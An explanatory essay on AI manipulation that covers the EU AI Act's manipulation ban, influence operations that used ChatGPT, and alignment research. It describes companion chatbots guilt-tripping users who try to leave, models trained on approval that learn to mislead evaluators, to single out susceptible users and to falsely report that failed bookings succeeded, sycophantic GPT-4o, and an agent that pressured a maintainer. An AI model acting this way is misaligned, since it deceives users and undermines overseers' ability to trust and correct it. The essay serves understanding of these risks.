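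To make an informed decision, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the system may be affecting their behaviour. An appreciable impairment is a substantial reduction in their ability to make such a decision. The Commission borrows EU consumer law's standard of the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. That standard suits an advertisement everyone sees better than a conversation tailored to one anxious person, so authorities may consider a specific individual when manipulation is highly personalised. The Court of Justice has also held, in a consumer case, that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. This matters for the borrower because the chatbot could frighten her without saying anything false.

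The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, authorities should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it accumulates, and whether it lasts. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally not significant. If the chatbot talked the borrower into a loan that cost her an extra £420, whether the harm was significant might depend on how poor she was and how many other customers had signed.

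She might have a better case under Article 5(1)(b), a separate ban on exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Over-indebtedness can count as such a situation. This ban also requires significant harm, but the person's ability to make an informed decision need not be appreciably impaired.

### What the ban leaves out

The European Commission explains the ban by appealing to dignity and autonomy, and says that manipulation can reduce people to tools for someone else's ends. Susser and colleagues could agree with all of this. But the ban's condition of significant harm excludes many cases in which only the method of influence is wrong. The Commission expects numerous cases in which a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques without reaching that threshold.

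The chatbot that secretly favoured sponsored books is probably one of them. It was manipulative on the hidden-influence view, and also on Klenk's view if the sponsorship, rather than the reader's interests, explains what it said. But little depends on the choice of a book, so a similar commercial system would be unlikely to cause significant harm. The ban would also not cover the chatbot that frightened the borrower into a cheaper loan.

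How the ban applies to failed attempts at manipulation is less clear. Even if a borrower sees through an AI system's lie about early repayment, authorities could act against the system if it was likely to cause significant harm to other customers. They would be judging the system by its probable effects, whereas an ethicist could object to the single lie.

The Act also exempts national-security uses, research before a system reaches the market, and purely personal use of AI. The personal-use exemption doesn't cover criminal activity, because the Commission doesn't regard crime as purely personal. A state's covert influence campaign might be exempt if it counted as a national-security use.

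In other respects the ban is broader than some of the philosophical accounts. It can cover influence that people notice, which the hidden-influence view excludes. It can also cover a system with no opinion about what anyone ought to feel, which is hard to count as manipulative under the trickery account. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that lawmakers broadened the provision after the Commission's first proposal.

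### Companion chatbots and the user's goodbye

Companion apps sell conversations with an artificial friend, partner or confidant, and many earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond when someone tries to leave.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of real conversations for 60 common parting expressions, including abbreviations and misspellings. Users said goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being app, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier study of loneliness. The rate exceeded 50% in the longest conversations, so a company that wanted to delay departures could often tell when its most engaged users were about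 to leave.

The researchers then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Character.ai, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. After four exchanges of messages, the user said goodbye and the researchers recorded the chatbot's reply. They found one of six manipulative tactics in 37% of the 1,200 farewells they analysed. Some replies made the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), some hinted at something the user would miss, and others described the companion as physically holding the user back. The abstract calls these "real farewells", but GPT-4o, a language model, played the users. The replies came from commercial products, so the result is evidence of what those products do. It is weaker evidence of how often customers meet the tactics, because customers may talk to a companion differently, and for months instead of a few minutes.

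De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people in four preregistered experiments with 3,300 American adults in total. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though people normally do so little after saying goodbye that even a large increase can mean a short delay. People stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. In the last experiment, the tactics also made people more likely to feel manipulated, to want to stop using the app, to criticise it to others and to think the company legally liable. Needy and coercive messages provoked the strongest negative reactions.

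An app that uses these tactics could meet several conditions of Article 5(1)(a) if it were offered in the EU. The replies exploit emotions just as the user is trying to leave, and they occur too often to be likely accidents. The study doesn't establish whether companies designed the tactics or the models learned them, but the ban doesn't depend on this. The experiments also provide evidence that the messages prolong conversations.

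It is harder to say whether the messages appreciably impair an informed decision, because a user who stays to write an angry reply probably knows what provoked it. An obvious guilt trip is also hard to classify as manipulation on the hidden-influence view, but easy on Klenk's account if the app used the message because it keeps people talking. The Commission's reading allows for influence that people notice but can't resist, although staying for a few more messages doesn't prove that someone was unable to leave.

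Proving significant harm is the biggest obstacle. A few unwanted minutes with a chatbot would hardly qualify. The European Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, encourages behaviour resembling addiction and may contribute to suicide. Making users feel guilty whenever they say goodbye might contribute to such dependence, but De Freitas and colleagues measured engagement and people's opinion of the app, so their results can't establish that it does. An authority would need evidence about users' health over months. If the users were children, it could turn to Article 5(1)(b), under which the Commission warns against systems that foster unhealthy attachment. Loneliness alone would not bring an adult under that provision, though Article 5(1)(a) might still apply.

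### Whether authorities can enforce the ban

Critics can object that the ban is too vague for companies to follow and too hard for authorities to enforce. The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative", "deceptive" or "significant harm", and the non-binding guidelines leave many questions to case-by-case assessment. The Commission recommends a narrow reading because of the fines, but also a comprehensive approach to harm because the Act is meant to ensure a high level of protection. A company could reasonably be unsure which applies to it. Psychological harm is a particular problem because it can build up slowly and, as the Commission admits, is hard to measure. Personalisation also makes evidence harder to collect. Carroll and colleagues report a legal scholar's warning that companies may produce so many individual versions of an advertisement that they cannot monitor or retrieve them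 all.

Defenders can reply that consumer law already uses open terms such as "average consumer", which courts make more precise case by case, and that a fixed list of forbidden tactics would soon be out of date. Authorities can also act on likely harm before it occurs, and they can ask whether the provider foresaw the risk and tried to reduce it. Without the harm condition, lawyers would have to separate manipulation from ordinary influence by technique alone, and philosophers haven't agreed on how to do that.

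This reply is more convincing about vagueness than about harm. Courts can clarify a phrase, but an authority would still need months of data to show that a companion app had damaged people's health. Other laws can help where the harm is smaller. EU consumer law, for example, prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's purchasing decisions, and it does not require proof that anyone's behaviour actually changed.

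By December 2026 there was little enforcement to test either side. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities have been enforcing the Act since 2 August 2026. Since that date, chatbots have also had to identify themselves as automated, but this would do little about the farewells, since people who download an AI companion already know what it is. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must also address harmful manipulation, which a separate European code of practice covers.

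The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned the safety and security of general-purpose models, and in another the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. These requests did not concern Article 5(1)(a). The Commission had opened an investigation into X's chatbot Grok over sexual images in January 2026, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. None of these steps is a decision or fine for harmful manipulation, although a national authority could be pursuing a case without publicity.

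Any action against a companion app might come from either the AI Office or a national authority, depending on who built the app's underlying model. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the general-purpose model they run on, while national authorities supervise most others.

On 2 December 2026 the EU added a ban on AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text, under which authorities don't have to show significant harm because the lack of consent is enough. This makes the ban closer to the ethicists' idea of a process harm than Article 5(1)(a) is.

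## Manipulation as a security threat: influence operations that used AI

Security specialists start from covert campaigns by states, which the EU's ban may exempt. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) calls the hazard "inauthentic, societal-scale manipulation" by malicious actors. It shares the ethicists' concept of manipulation, taking its definition from Susser and colleagues, but adds an adversary who intends harm, a target population such as the voters in an election, and coordinated activity that conceals its origin. The adversary may be a government, a political party, a contractor, a group of activists or someone motivated only by money.

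Inauthentic activity doesn't have to involve a false statement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that probably belonged to staff of a private technology company in China, working for provincial governments. The operators had ChatGPT write comments in which supposed Americans complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and fake accounts on X posted them next to links to genuine news reports. A reader could check the reports, find them accurate and still be wrong about who was complaining. An evaluator looking for manipulative tactics in the text alone might find none. OpenAI found no sign that the comments spread much beyond the fake accounts. OpenAI needs data centres itself, which is a reason for some caution about how it presents its critics.

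Influence operations used to need a large staff. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 at Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) published almost 1,000 items a week at the peak of its work on the 2016 American election. One person with a language model could draft that many posts in a day, translate them and invent authors for them. In the cases that follow, operators mostly gave their instructions in Russian or Chinese, and some had the models write posts in English, Spanish or German.

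### Three operations from 2025 and 2026

Rybar is a network on Telegram and X whose main Russian-language channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), people linked to Rybar used ChatGPT to write and translate posts that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine. They also generated batches of English comments, which then appeared on accounts with no declared connection to the network. Many of the accounts that posted the material had tens of thousands of followers, but OpenAI found no mainstream news outlet that repeated it. One user also asked for help with proposals for covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious with an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no activity there that matched the proposals.

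The second operation targeted Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and is now prime minister. In October 2025 a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her, and it refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the operators had apparently gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag named in the report and found it on X, YouTube, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, alongside cartoons of Takaichi, some labelled as AI-generated. No YouTube video had more than four views, the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108, and most posts on X had no engagement at all. The investigators concluded that the operation had achieved little, though they probably saw only part of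 it, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

That campaign belonged to a much larger programme. The user's reports describe hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, Chinese AI models running on the operators' own machines, and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics of the Chinese Communist Party. Operators said they had spread a false obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, with photographs of a gravestone. The Chinese service of Voice of America had independently reported such a hoax in 2023. The operators also claimed to have filed thousands of complaints against another critic, Hui Bo, until X restricted his account. OpenAI couldn't confirm the complaints, but the account was under restriction in November 2025. None of this depends on changing anyone's opinion of the Party, so it is closer to coercion than to persuasion, but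 security specialists study it under the same heading as propaganda.

The third operation created a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among them on its website. It published an index of national "sovereignty" that presented Russia favorably. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces much of the institute's promotion to operators in Russia, who used ChatGPT to write posts advertising the site and to draw logos for a dozen Telegram channels. The site's articles didn't come from ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, including a paper on migration that the site credited to a professor of food science. The posts received few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000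 followers each. OpenAI judged the immediate impact limited and thought the fake institution mattered more than its audience, because the operators could have expanded it over time.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, whose product the operators misused. OpenAI can read their prompts, which outside researchers can't, but it can't see what they do with other companies' models, which they used for most of the work in the Takaichi case. The progress reports may also be exaggerated, because officials have reasons to make a campaign sound bigger when they describe it to their superiors.

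### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a language model

Threat reports seldom show what AI added, because nobody knows how the same operation would have done without it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a case that allows a comparison. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that DCWeekly.org, which looked like an American news site, belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word, mainly from *The Gateway Pundit* and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date, its operators used a language model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators carelessly published fragments of the model's output that identified it as OpenAI's GPT-3.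 Other fragments mentioned instructions to favour Republicans and to treat American support for Ukraine with cynicism. The operators also used AI to score articles, presumably to decide which ones to rewrite.

Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that the site's daily output after it adopted AI was 2.4 times what it had been before. Output had slowed in the two months before adoption, so the researchers used the busier months before that as their baseline, which makes the estimate more conservative. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, such as the size of the team.

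They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics, based on a rise in average entropy from 0.29 to 0.45. Entropy is low when an article sticks to one topic and higher when it covers several. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they averaged the entropy of individual articles. A site that published one article on each of 28 topics would score close to zero if each article kept to its topic. The shift in subject matter is easier to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier's average score for whether an article mentioned guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Articles about the wars in Ukraine and Israel did not account for the increase.

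To compare persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones did slightly better, but neither that difference nor the difference in credibility was statistically significant. Ten articles per period on one subject are too few to prove that the two kinds were equally persuasive. Still, human writers at partisan outlets wrote the older articles, which makes them a serious standard, and the model's output roughly matched them. In this operation, AI increased the supply of propaganda without making each article more convincing.

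The survey doesn't show how many people chose to read the site. The site's greatest known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The researchers think the AI-written articles served mainly as a backdrop that made such stories look like the work of a real newspaper. The model may have helped the yacht story succeed in that way, but the study can't show how much.

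### Grading an operation by how far it spreads

Investigators need a way to compare operations that are still running, and OpenAI uses the one proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020). Nimmo, then head of investigations at the social media analysis company Graphika, starts with where an operation first plants its message and looks for "breakouts", when real people carry the message into a new community. Either Nimmo or OpenAI graded each example in the table.

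| Category | How far the message has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Chinese comments on X attacking American tariffs and technology policy (2026 report) |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without any breakout | A pro-Chinese spam network called Spamouflage Dragon, as of 2020 |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Rybar (top of the category) and the Burke Institute (lower end) |
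| Four | Mainstream media | Articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin" on African news sites (low end) |
| Five | Politicians or celebrities repeat it | The musician Roger Waters's false claim that Syrian rescue workers were "fake" |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or contains a call for violence | Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails in 2016 |

By these rules the campaign against Takaichi was probably in Category Two, since it appeared on several platforms and there is no sign that real users spread it. The yacht story would reach Category Five, because members of Congress repeated it.

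The Godsin case is harder to grade. A single ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote articles and posts that praised Russia's role in Africa and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Some appeared on Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets. One page had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, so on Facebook alone the operation would have stayed in the lowest categories. But real news sites published the long articles, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database. It found his name on 53 articles, at least one in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*. Publication by news outlets puts the operation in Category Four. It goes no higher because OpenAI reports no politician or celebrity repeating the articles.

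The grade is slightly too high. In a note to the scale, Nimmo counts a message as having reached traditional media only if it appears in an outlet's main form of publication, such as a newspaper's printed edition, but OpenAI documents the Godsin articles on websites. The grade also puts the operation above Rybar, although one post from Rybar's batch of comments had more than 150,000 views and nobody knows how many people read Godsin. The scale ranks operations by the boundaries their messages cross, and a message can cross one with very few readers.

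Nimmo's scale grades an operation's potential impact. It doesn't measure changes in opinion, and Nimmo doesn't claim that it does. To measure those changes, investigators would need to poll the target population before, during and after the campaign, but they usually discover a campaign when it is already under way. Comments on social media show only what the commenters think. Nimmo therefore tracks the spread of the message, which he can observe, reasoning that an operation can't persuade a community that never sees its message. An operation could get a high grade because a politician repeated its false claim in a debate, even if everyone else rejected the claim.

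One of his Category Six examples had hardly any effect. In May 2016 the IRA secretly organised two opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston and invited one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. The scale is meant to help investigators judge urgency, and one who discovered the plan beforehand would have been right to treat it as urgent.

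SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous way to assess influence is to compare people's behaviour with what it would probably have been without the operation. By that standard, these grades don't measure influence. They are also poor evidence of a trend. The Decoder reported that no operation in an earlier OpenAI report had gone above Category Two, whereas two in the February 2026 report reached Category Four. But both got there by placing articles on news sites, and OpenAI doesn't say that editors accepted the articles because of AI.

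Some operations do not need a wide audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* cites a case that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in April 2025. A commercial service had used AI to run fake social media personas that promoted political views for its clients. Anthropic thought operations that build relationships inside a community needed a separate measure, because the Breakout Scale measures how far messages spread. The harassment of Chinese dissidents is a more extreme case, because an operation can succeed by frightening one person into silence, even though it may never leave Category One.

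### Groups of AI agents that imitate public agreement

In all these cases, people ran the operation and used AI for parts of the work. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* warns of systems that would need far fewer people. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. A swarm could be harder to detect than older networks of fake accounts, which tend to post similar things at similar times, because each agent could behave like a different person.

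The main danger they describe is false consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to think, and a swarm could make an opinion look popular in many communities at once. Agreement is good evidence only when people reach it independently. If 101 people independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being correct, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is no more reliable than that source. A swarm would present copied answers as if they were independent. Each message might be polite, accurate and easy to reject, but the swarm would still manipulate people by making the number of speakers seem larger than it is.

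Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional. They expect more damage where platforms reward engagement and do little to verify who is speaking, and less if people move to smaller communities or rely more on accountable news outlets. They also think that exposing a swarm could do harm, since people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting real ones.

The operations described above suggest instead that distribution and attention limit influence. Text was already easy to get. DCWeekly copied its articles before it had a model to rewrite them, and the Burke Institute was still copying in 2026. The most direct evidence is a batch of seven posts that a Rybar user generated with one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most viewed, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. The least viewed, from an account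 with 827 followers, had 57. The first post had about 2,600 times as many views as the second, but less than four times as many per follower. OpenAI concluded that the size of the account probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. Six posts with different wording are not a controlled experiment, and some followers may be fake, but the gap in views is very large.

Earlier Russian campaigns had the same difficulty. CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* describes Doppelganger, an operation that experimented with AI-written articles on fake news sites. Analysts at Meta had not seen real users share those sites much on the company's platforms. Another pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, sends its fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation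 Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. This suggests that its operators cannot easily find an audience on their own.

Both those who worry about AI influence operations and those who doubt the threat can cite Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA). Newspapers reported that up to 126 million Americans might have seen its posts on Facebook. On Twitter, however, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human staff, who are expensive and slow to learn what works. A sceptic could reply that even if AI had made the IRA faster and cheaper, most of the extra posts would have gone to the same 1% of users.

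The sceptic's answer is persuasive for operations that use AI only to write, but less so for swarms, because agents that spend months making friends in a community would be building their own audience. It also doesn't apply to operations that aren't aimed at human readers. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, whose sites attract few visitors and seem designed for the software that collects training data for language models. If that works, chatbots would repeat the network's claims to people it couldn't reach on its own.

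Much therefore depends on whether AI agents can win genuine followers without relying on the existing audience of a network like Rybar or a real newspaper. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* gives reasons to think they could, but no example of a full swarm that has done so. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, from October 2026, found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, though it judged that the components were improving quickly and becoming easier to obtain.

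## Manipulation as an alignment failure: models trained on human approval

In an influence operation, someone deliberately uses a model to mislead people. Alignment researchers also worry about models that learn to mislead people through ordinary training, even though their developers only wanted good answers. This can happen because developers often use human approval to measure quality, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

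### How approval can reward wrong answers

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of a model's answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. They then adjust the main model until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. None of these steps requires anyone to establish whether an answer is true. If the raters overlook a certain kind of error, the reward model learns not to penalize it, and training can make that error more common.

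Suppose a lender's chatbot answers 100 questions about loan contracts and gets 60 right. The rater approves 90% of the right answers and, being short of time, 30% of the wrong ones. A second version, tried during training, is no more accurate but sounds more certain, and the rater approves 60% of its wrong answers. The table compares these two versions with two others.

| Version of the chatbot | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total approved |
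|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 (54 approved) | 40 (12 approved) | 66 |
| Sounds more certain | 60 (54 approved) | 40 (24 approved) | 78 |
| More accurate | 80 (72 approved) | 20 (6 approved) | 78 |
| Sounds more certain but is less accurate | 50 (45 approved) | 50 (30 approved) | 75 |

Sounding more certain earns the chatbot as much reward as raising its accuracy from 60% to 80%, and it may be much easier to learn. Even the version that is wrong half the time earns more reward than the original. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by what an output is likely to do, so the resulting answers could be manipulative even though nobody intended them to be.

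### Evaluators misled by a model trained on ratings

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they used a few simple tests that roughly predicted what human evaluators would approve.

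The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the work came from a model before or after RLHF.

Evaluators approved more of the models' work after training, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, but the work was hardly more correct. Instead, they accepted wrong answers more often, with the rate rising from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialised reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Carelessness doesn't explain the increase, since the evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' work.

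Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study. A method that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading behaviour that a model learns by accident.

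In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to these results. They examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages very short. By a language model's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the model being trained could learn little except how to sound convincing. The software also cut about a third of the programming problems short.

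The critics repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It was also absent when they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, so the original result may have depended on more than the missing text. However, the model learned little in that test. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or the other two experiments. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

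The increase of about 24 points is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does, but better evidence of what can happen when a reward has no connection with the truth. Alignment researchers expect something similar when AI systems do work that their supervisors can't check. They usually imagine a model that knows the right answer and a supervisor who doesn't, whereas in this experiment the model was mostly guessing too.

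### Training that singles out susceptible users

Companies can also train a model on feedback from its users, which is free to collect and reflects what customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users and give each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained a small model on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

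The experiments used four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel and other bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. The model had already had safety training and behaved acceptably at the start, apart from some of its advice about risky choices. Within a few rounds of training, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. For example, when a booking failed, users gave the model poor ratings if it admitted the failure. They couldn't see the failure themselves, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

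Realistically, not every user in the therapy setting would reward bad advice, so the researchers made only a small share of users susceptible. These users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their habits, while advising everyone else properly. Training on approval produces this behaviour because a model earns the most approval by giving each kind of user what that user rewards.

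Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If a model mistreats only 2% of users, a developer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues found that their model scored no differently from the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings and led to subtler manipulation in others.

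The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while proposing to manipulate that user. This looks like intent, but the researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answers.

The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers' instructions determined which users would reward harmful answers, so it can't show how many real users do so. The researchers reply that a small minority would be enough. They also point out that a model usually knows much more about its users than about paid raters, whom it can influence only with tactics that work on the average rater.

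### Sycophancy in products

A version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users in trials had liked the update. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

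Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in products. They think there is a weaker case that training on feedback from paid raters has this effect, because the main experiment with such raters is the one they criticise.

Flattery can also affect people's judgement. In experiments reported in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues had people talk to chatbots about personal conflicts. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more. A company that trained a chatbot on ratings from such conversations would be rewarding it for making its users' judgement worse.

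Sycophancy isn't always manipulation, since a chatbot may agree with someone who is right. Even harmful sycophancy differs from the manipulation that security specialists study, because the model isn't promoting a particular message. A sycophantic chatbot will tell the borrower with the credit-card debt that waiting is sensible if she wants to put off dealing with it, but will praise her for acting quickly if she wants to take the bank loan today.

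### Why oversight makes persuasion more important

A chatbot that misleads a customer mostly harms that customer, but a model that misleads the people who check its work may lead them to approve faulty work, reward the same behaviour in the next round of training and believe that a safeguard works when it doesn't. Many safeguards rely partly on human judgement, including training ratings, reviews of test results and decisions to release a model. A model that can mislead people could weaken all of these at once, which is the main reason alignment researchers take persuasion seriously.

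The argument doesn't require a model with hostile goals, because the rater's mistakes were enough in the loan contract example. But a model whose goals its developers would reject could gain much more from misleading them, because their approval would keep it in use.

Persuasion might also become dangerous earlier than other abilities. A company can train a model to persuade through conversations that last minutes, and can collect feedback on millions of them. Training a model to carry out plans over months is harder. Even a modest decline in how well people reason together could matter, because society would be slower to notice and fix its problems, including those with AI.

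Some alignment researchers doubt that persuasion is a separate threat. Getting a model to give correct explanations when merely convincing ones would earn the same reward is one case of the general problem of making AI systems do what people want. Progress on that problem should help with persuasion too. A system that could plan far ahead in pursuit of its own goals would also have other ways of gaining power, and manipulation might not be the most important. People may also be hard to manipulate. Political campaigns change few minds, and humans have had a long time to become wary of strangers who want something from them.

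However, solving alignment in the narrow sense of making a model follow its operator's instructions would not remove all of the danger. An operator could use a perfectly obedient model to entrench an ideology or keep a population loyal to a government, which would concern both alignment researchers and security specialists. A well-meaning developer could also do damage by building its own mistaken assumptions into a model that millions of people consult.

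People outside AI companies also exercise oversight, for example when a software project's maintainer decides whether to accept a contribution. In July 2026, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, an agent pressured a real software maintainer, and the maintainer refused its code. A single refusal doesn't show how often such pressure would succeed.

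### Whether persuasive models can help their judges

Persuasive models could help with oversight. In debate, an approach proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks a winner. Its supporters hope that lies will be harder to defend than the truth when an opponent has an incentive to expose them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate between language models using questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories and quote from them, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% with no help.

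The researchers also made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win approval. They measured the effect on AI judges. More persuasive models made the judges more accurate in debates, but less accurate when a single model advised them. Greater persuasiveness could therefore help or harm oversight, depending on whether another model argued back.

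This finding comes from an unusual situation, in which the debaters' only advantage was having read the story and the judges could rely on verified quotations. When supervisors face a system that reasons better than they do, there may be no text to quote. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them, but the adviser was easy to beat because it had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only on tasks where the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, and it brought little or no benefit on the others.

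In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that a critic helps a weak judge when the critic is better at recognising errors. In their experiments, one model solved a coding or logic problem, another gave its opinion of the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible because a judge has little to gain from a critic that knows no more than the judge.

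People may benefit from debate in cases where AI judges don't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well. The debaters had no hidden text. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

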